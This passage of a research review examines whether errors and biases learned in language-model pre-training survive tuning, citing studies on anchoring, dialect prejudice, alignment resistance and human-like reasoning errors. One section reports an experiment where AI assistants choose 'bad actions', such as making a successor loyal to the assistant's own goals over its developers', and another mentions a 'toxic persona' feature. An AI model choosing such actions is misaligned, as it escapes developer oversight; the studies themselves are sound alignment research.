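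They scored each model on 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked how much the model would allocate to some purpose, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the model's average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each model's 32 scores form a profile, and the researchers measured how far apart the profiles were.

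Itzhak and colleagues found that the biases of models with different base models were on average 12 percent further apart than those of models with the same one. The difference was only 4 percent when they grouped models by tuning data, and 1 percent when they grouped them at random. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other people had tuned. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pre-training.

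The design is a good one, but OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their training text, so the effect of the base model isn't purely an effect of text. The scores before tuning raise a bigger problem:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
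| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The base models showed almost none of these biases, and the large scores appeared only after tuning. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model acquires a "latent bias" in pre-training and that tuning brings it out. They infer this bias from behaviour and didn't look for it in the activations. A base model might also score near zero because it often fails to answer the question. The swap therefore shows that pre-training affects which biases a tuned model will have, but it doesn't show that the model had learned those errors before tuning and kept them.

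### Training against a prejudice

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) used three methods to train Llama 3 8B on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Doing the training themselves let them see its effect on dialect prejudice more directly than comparing two OpenAI models would. The model's associations with explicitly named racial groups shifted fairly easily, but its associations with dialect kept the same overall pattern. Longer training and other sets of preferences made little difference.

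With one method, the association scores for personality traits rose by an average of 0.175. The rise was similar for most traits, favourable and unfavourable, so the pattern stayed the same. When the researchers first tuned the model on 100,000 instructions, the average rise was only 0.053. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning makes biases harder to change.

Llama 3 was an odd model for this test because it linked African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found a plainly negative stereotype in older models. The preference data also weren't designed to correct dialect prejudice. In one experiment the researchers translated the data into African American English, which exposed the model to more of the dialect but didn't directly train it to judge the dialect's speakers differently.

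Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. This reduced its bias in rating intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation when it rated tweets separately. The improvement was less consistent when it compared them side by side. Training aimed directly at the prejudice can therefore reduce it, but the reduction here depended on how the researchers asked the question.

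### Returning to the pre-training text

Even a successful correction may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a tuned model to two springs joined end to end, one much stiffer than the other. Pulling on them mostly stretches the weaker spring. Similarly, they argue, further training does far more damage to what a model learned from a small tuning set than to what it learned from an enormous pre-training set. In simplified form,

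$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{tune}}|\,\Delta_{\text{tune}}$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how much worse the model fits that dataset after the further training. If the pre-training set is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the tuning set should deteriorate roughly 10,000 times as much. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions about how the data are distributed, and Ji and colleagues name this as its main theoretical weakness.

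The researchers fine-tuned small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers did better at first but worse after the second round of training. A higher starting point could explain a steeper fall, but not why these models ended up below the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

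However, the second round of training rewarded the behaviour the researchers were looking for, so the models may have moved towards the new data rather than back towards their pre-training text. A better test would use unrelated text for the second round and check whether the old behaviour returned. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies that come closer to this test, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. The experiments also used film reviews and safe answers, so they do not show whether a model would return to a mistaken view of people.

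### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most direct way to test whether an influence from pre-training lasts is to change the pre-training text and keep everything else the same. This is expensive, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did it with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each and added synthetic documents to the pre-training text for two of them. These documents made up about 1 percent of the text and showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

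They then told the models that they were AI assistants and had them choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written documents to match some of the questions but not others. The base models chose the bad action this often:

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
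|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received identical post-training on instructions and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9 percent for the model whose pre-training text included documents about well-behaved AI. Apart from chance differences between training runs, the models differed only in their pre-training text, so this is strong evidence that the content of that text can affect a model even after post-training.

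After post-training, the model trained with extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But they also report that some other ways of adding such documents led to a lasting increase in bad choices.

Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the final 1 percent of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate of bad choices was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were added throughout. This makes it less plausible that pre-training has lasting effects simply because it comes first.

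The post-training in this study was mild by current standards. It included no training to reason, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information. The study also tests how a model plays an AI assistant, which may depend more on persona features than on what the model has learned about other minds. The same design would work for the belief about liars. Researchers could add stories in which liars always look away, give every model the same post-training, and then ask what a liar is likely to do.

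### Larger models and stronger predictions

In Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models predicted text in African American English better but showed more prejudice when dialect was the only clue to a speaker's race. This is as expected if the models copied the prejudice from text. If it came from poor knowledge of the dialect, it should have decreased as the models got larger. Prejudice did decrease with size when African Americans were explicitly named.

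Some reasoning errors also became more human-like in larger models. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new versions of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. Many people answer 30 days, but the right answer is 59.

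| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer because they mostly failed to understand the question. Models large enough to understand it gave the tempting answer more often than people did, but the error almost disappeared in ChatGPT. In a separate test, on questions containing a hidden false assumption, the share of correct answers rose from 18 percent for GPT-3-davinci-003 to 88 percent for ChatGPT-4. Anyone extrapolating from the GPT-3 models would have expected these errors to get worse.

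Larger models can also become less like people without any post-training. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies of how well language models predict reading times. People read predictable words faster, so a model whose predictions resemble a reader's should predict which words will slow the reader down. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting text also fitted reading times better, but since then the relationship has reversed.

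Oh and Linzen's explanation is that newer models predict text better than people can. An American child has heard or read at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore likely to predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace, which many readers have forgotten or never knew. It can also access every earlier word exactly. People stumble over "The old man the boat" because they first take "man" to be a noun, but models show only mild difficulty.

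Many human errors leave little trace in text, which limits how far a model can copy them. A reader who misunderstands a sentence or forgets which characters were in the room doesn't usually write that down. The story's writer normally kept track of who was there, so learning the reader's lapse would do little to help a model predict the story. People do express stereotypes in writing, however. A model trained on text should therefore be much more likely to copy a novelist's mistaken beliefs about lying than a tired reader's confusion about what a character knows.

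### What reasoning and other post-training remove

Most of ChatGPT's answers to the puzzles included written steps, which might have helped it catch a tempting wrong answer before giving it. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this by asking for the shortest answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 percent. The models therefore mostly avoided the error even without written steps.

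OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to show why. Human feedback alone probably doesn't explain the change, because GPT-3-davinci-003 made the error and seems to be the model that Hofmann and colleagues describe as trained with human feedback. Practice on similar puzzles could explain it. After seven solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on puzzles like the one about the bats rose from 12 to 92 percent. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, though, so without them the model would make the error again. A model can therefore stop making an error and still have the tendency that caused it.

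*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching on written reasoning reduced implicit social bias in some model families. It did not remove associations unrelated to social groups, such as negative associations with words that people rate as neutral. The paper suggests that reasoning may bring answers into line with values developers stressed in training. This would explain the selective effect, but it would also mean that the social associations might still be there when reasoning is off.

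In the false-belief tests, more reasoning made o1 better at telling which characters were mistaken, but it didn't help o3-mini.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models on a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. In one experiment, people press E if a string of letters such as "seaplane" is a word and R if it isn't. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the key a person pressed.

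Tuned models almost always predicted people's responses worse than their base versions did. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training to reason. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. The difference was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's mental shortcuts and biases, and that training to give correct answers overwrites them.

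If that is right, it is evidence against persistence. But a model can predict people worse without making fewer human errors. It might also be worse at predicting their correct answers, or how much they vary from one trial to the next. The researchers say the tuned models' more predictable output can't fully explain the result, because it shouldn't have lowered their accuracy, which fell. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes post-training as moving models towards "a much narrower text distribution" than pre-training, which may also contribute. The differences are small, so tuned models probably keep most of what their base versions had learned about how people respond.

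These results seem to conflict with Studdiford and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning made models' similarity choices about objects more human-like. But a base model could do badly in that study by failing to follow the instructions, whereas in Psych-201 it only has to continue a transcript, which pre-training prepares it to do. The new results therefore support the suspicion that tuning mainly made the models in the earlier study better at the similarity task.

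Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices, predicted human responses 0.28 standard deviations better than its base version, even in experiments outside its training data.

### When an error would be hard to remove

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that removing an error a model learned from text must damage what else it learned from the same text. ChatGPT lost the intuitive errors of earlier models while becoming more capable, and extra documents about badly behaved AI didn't make Tice and colleagues' model worse than the baseline after post-training. To argue that removing an error must do such damage, one also has to assume that the error and some useful ability depend on the same representation.

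Suppose a model learns from novels the mistaken idea that liars look away. If it represents dishonesty along one direction in its activations, and uses that direction to predict both that liars say false things and that they look away, removing the direction would correct the error but also make the model worse at recognising lies. If it stores the link between lying and looking away separately, training could remove the link with little effect on its ability to recognise lies. Both kinds of model could learn the error from the same novels and give the same wrong answers, so knowing the error's source and the model's answers would not be enough to tell how hard the error is to remove.

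An intervention could test whether a model's judgments about lying depend on a mistake learned from text, such as the idea that liars look away. Researchers would find the activations that lead the model to predict that a liar looks away, remove them, and check whether the model could still identify who was lying. Removing an equal amount of unrelated information would show how much of any drop in accuracy was due to removing those activations in particular. If post-training had already stopped the mistake, researchers could first fine-tune the model briefly on unrelated text. If the mistake came back, post-training had only suppressed it.

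Some existing results are weak evidence of shared representations. Larger models were both better at predicting African American English and more prejudiced against its speakers, though both could have increased with model size without sharing a representation. GPT-4o may use its "toxic persona" feature both to write villains and to behave like one. Pushing activations away from that feature suppressed the misbehaviour, so even an error with a shared representation can be easy to suppress. Suppressing it would make the model worse at something else, perhaps at writing convincing villains.

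None of the studies discussed here shows that an error about mental states shares a representation with the ability to track them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues come closest, finding that a single change to OLMo 2's activations improved its answers about false beliefs but worsened those about true ones. But the change may have affected how the model processed the wording of the sentence rather than how it represented anyone's belief. The trade-off also isn't inevitable, since o1 improved on true beliefs and remained accurate on false ones. A stronger test would be to train a model until it stopped treating well-informed characters as mistaken, then check whether it had become worse at recognising characters who really were mistaken.
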